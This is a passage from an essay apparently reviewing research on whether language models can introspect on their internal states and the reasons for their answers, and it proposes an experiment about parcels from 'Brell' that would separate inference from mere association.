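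Singh and colleagues found another flaw in an existing test of privileged access. Models had to sort sentences into two groups that researchers had defined by the models' own internal activity. The models could have done this without access to that activity, because the groups happened to follow ordinary features of the sentences. Simple classifiers that received only the input words, before any of the network's layers had processed them, did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues defined a group by an arbitrary internal pattern unrelated to such features, the models did little better than always choosing the larger group.

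They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that is more directly relevant to reasons. The models received statements that contradicted what they knew, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict how strongly their internal activity favoured their stored knowledge or the false statement. A model that could do this might be able to say whether an answer rested on memory or on the prompt. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of simple classifiers that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

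| | Strength of stored knowledge: model | Strength of stored knowledge: classifier | Strength of false statement: model | Strength of false statement: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers never saw the false statement, so they had no conflict to introspect on. Perhaps models hold some facts more firmly than others, and it is possible to tell which from the names. The models might still have introspected, but their accuracy is not evidence that they did.

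### Reporting what drove a decision

Researchers can rule out such guesses by giving a model preferences that nobody could predict. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett 2025) describes models that learned to choose between options according to random weights on the options' features. The training showed the models which option to choose but never stated the weights. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, and further training on such reports also improved their explanations of other complex decisions.

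Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the same design to look for what makes such reports grounded. Each fictional character has five weights for some kind of product. The value of an option *x* to the character is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *minᵢ*) / (*maxᵢ* − *minᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the weight on feature *i*, *xᵢ* is the option's value for that feature, and *minᵢ* and *maxᵢ* are the lowest and highest values the feature can take. Suppose, with only two features, that Gregor Samsa gives a washing machine's capacity a weight of 40 and its noise a weight of −60. Capacity ranges from 4 to 12 kilograms and noise from 40 to 80 decibels. A machine with 10 kilograms and 70 decibels scores 30 − 45 = −15. One with 6 kilograms and 50 decibels scores 10 − 15 = −5, so Samsa should choose the smaller, quieter machine.

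Atkinson and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 such characters. In separate conversations, where the model could not see its choices, they asked it for the weights. They then compared its reports with the weights that best explained its choices. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

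So a model can act on preferences for some time before it can report them. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate reporting begins once the preferences are stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce words to use them. In support of this, a smaller model that could not report its preferences accurately reported them much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

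They also compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair gave accurate reports. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. This comparison doesn't require reading the reports, so it could help when nobody can check whether they are true.

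This is much better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, because the reports and the choices seem to draw on the same stored preferences. But the reports describe how the model generally chooses, not what caused a particular choice, and the model that gives them has made no choice in that conversation. A woman may know that she cares about noise and still be wrong that noise decided her latest purchase, if she bought the machine because it was the last one in the shop. Singh and colleagues make the related point that the reports in Plunkett's results may come from stored self-knowledge instead of observation of the process as it happens.

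Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, address particular answers more directly. They trained models to describe what information an internal feature carries, how internal states affect one another, and how particular words in the input influence an output. They used existing methods of inspecting networks to decide which descriptions were correct. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe cases they had not seen. A model usually learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other was more capable.

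When someone says why she reached a conclusion, we want something close to a description of how one internal state affected another. However, a model's advantage over other models at describing itself might again come partly from its resemblance to itself. Even a correct description would not show whether a premise influenced the answer by supporting it or through a deviant chain, like the one that led from Sylvia to the scalded leg.

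### From noticing a state to knowing one's reason

A model may be unable to report some of its internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and others that Zou and colleagues cite, characterises which representations a model can put into words. The title borrows a term from theories of consciousness, where a global workspace is a shared store of information that many mental processes can use. If this is right, there is a principled difference between what a model can talk about and the rest of what happens inside it.

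But a model could have both its premise and its conclusion in such a workspace and still not detect how they were connected. In the Dallas example, it might correctly report that it had represented Texas and that it had answered "Austin". It would need more information to report that the answer depended on Texas, and more still to report that it had used Texas as a reason.

Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a state. In the experiment with imposed words, researchers ask models about the connection between a state and an output, but the models answer at least partly by checking whether the two match. Studies of trained preferences test whether a model knows what its decisions generally depend on. None of these studies compares a conclusion that a model inferred from a premise with the same conclusion when that premise merely caused it.

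### An experiment that would test for inference

An experiment could do this in two parts. The first would put a model in the position of Turri's butcher, who has two good reasons for one judgment. Researchers would tell the model that a parcel comes from Brell and has a red label. They would also tell it that parcels from Brell contain glass, parcels from Orn contain wood, parcels with red labels contain glass, and parcels with green labels contain wool. They would then ask what is in the parcel, and the model would immediately answer "glass".

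While the model computes this answer, researchers block information about either the origin or the label from reaching the answer, but leave both premises represented elsewhere in the network. They then remove the block and ask the model whether its answer rested on the origin or the label. Reading the conversation would not help the model, because the text and the answer are the same in both cases. Knowing which premises it had represented would not help either, because it represented both.

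The second part would give the model two ways to get from one premise to the conclusion. The researchers first train the model on text in which "Brell" often appears near "glass", though no sentence says how they are related, until the name alone prompts the word. They store the effects of this training in an add-on to the network that they can switch off. The prompt now leaves out the label but keeps the rules about origins. In some runs, they switch the add-on off while the model answers, so that it has to use the rule about Brell. In others, they leave it on and block the rules, so that only the association can produce "glass". They then undo these changes and ask the model whether it used the rule or the name simply brought the word to mind.

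Before trusting any report, the researchers would need to confirm what had produced each answer. They could change the premises or rules, while keeping the same blocks in place, and look for these results:

| What should have produced "glass" | Replace Brell with Orn | Replace the red label with a green one | Change the rule so that parcels from Brell contain wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin (part one) | "wood" | "glass" | "wood" |
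| The label (part one) | "glass" | "wool" | "glass" |
| The rule about Brell (part two) | "wood" | no label | "wood" |
| The association with Brell (part two) | no longer reliably "glass" | no label | "glass" |

The last column separates inference from association. In both versions of part two, the model's representation of Brell helps cause the answer, but the answer follows what the prompt says about Brell in only one version.

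A model might pass by recognising the researchers' interference instead of the route to its answer. The researchers could check for this by switching the add-on on and off when the parcel comes from Orn, a name with no learned association. The answer would come from the rule either way, so if the report changed with the add-on, it would be tracking the interference. They could check the blocks similarly by hiding sentences irrelevant to the answer.

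A failure would also need careful interpretation, because the network may keep no record of how it produced the answer, leaving introspection nothing to recover. The researchers could look for a record by training a classifier like Ferrara's on the internal activity that remains after the answer, to distinguish runs that used the rule from runs that used the association. If the classifier succeeded and the model did not, the model would have the information but be unable to report it. If the model succeeded, the researchers could replace the remaining activity from a run that used the rule with activity from a run that used the association, just before asking their question. A report grounded in that activity should then change, even though the conversation would be word for word the same.

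Researchers should first test the model without training it on such questions, then train it on correct reports about some names and rules and test it on others. A second model should receive the same examples and conversations without access to the first model's internal activity. This second model should do no better than chance. If it does better, the conversations contain a clue that the researchers missed.

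A model might well pass part one and fail part two. It would then detect that its answer depended on the parcel coming from Brell, but might report that it had inferred the contents from the rule even when the name had only triggered the word.
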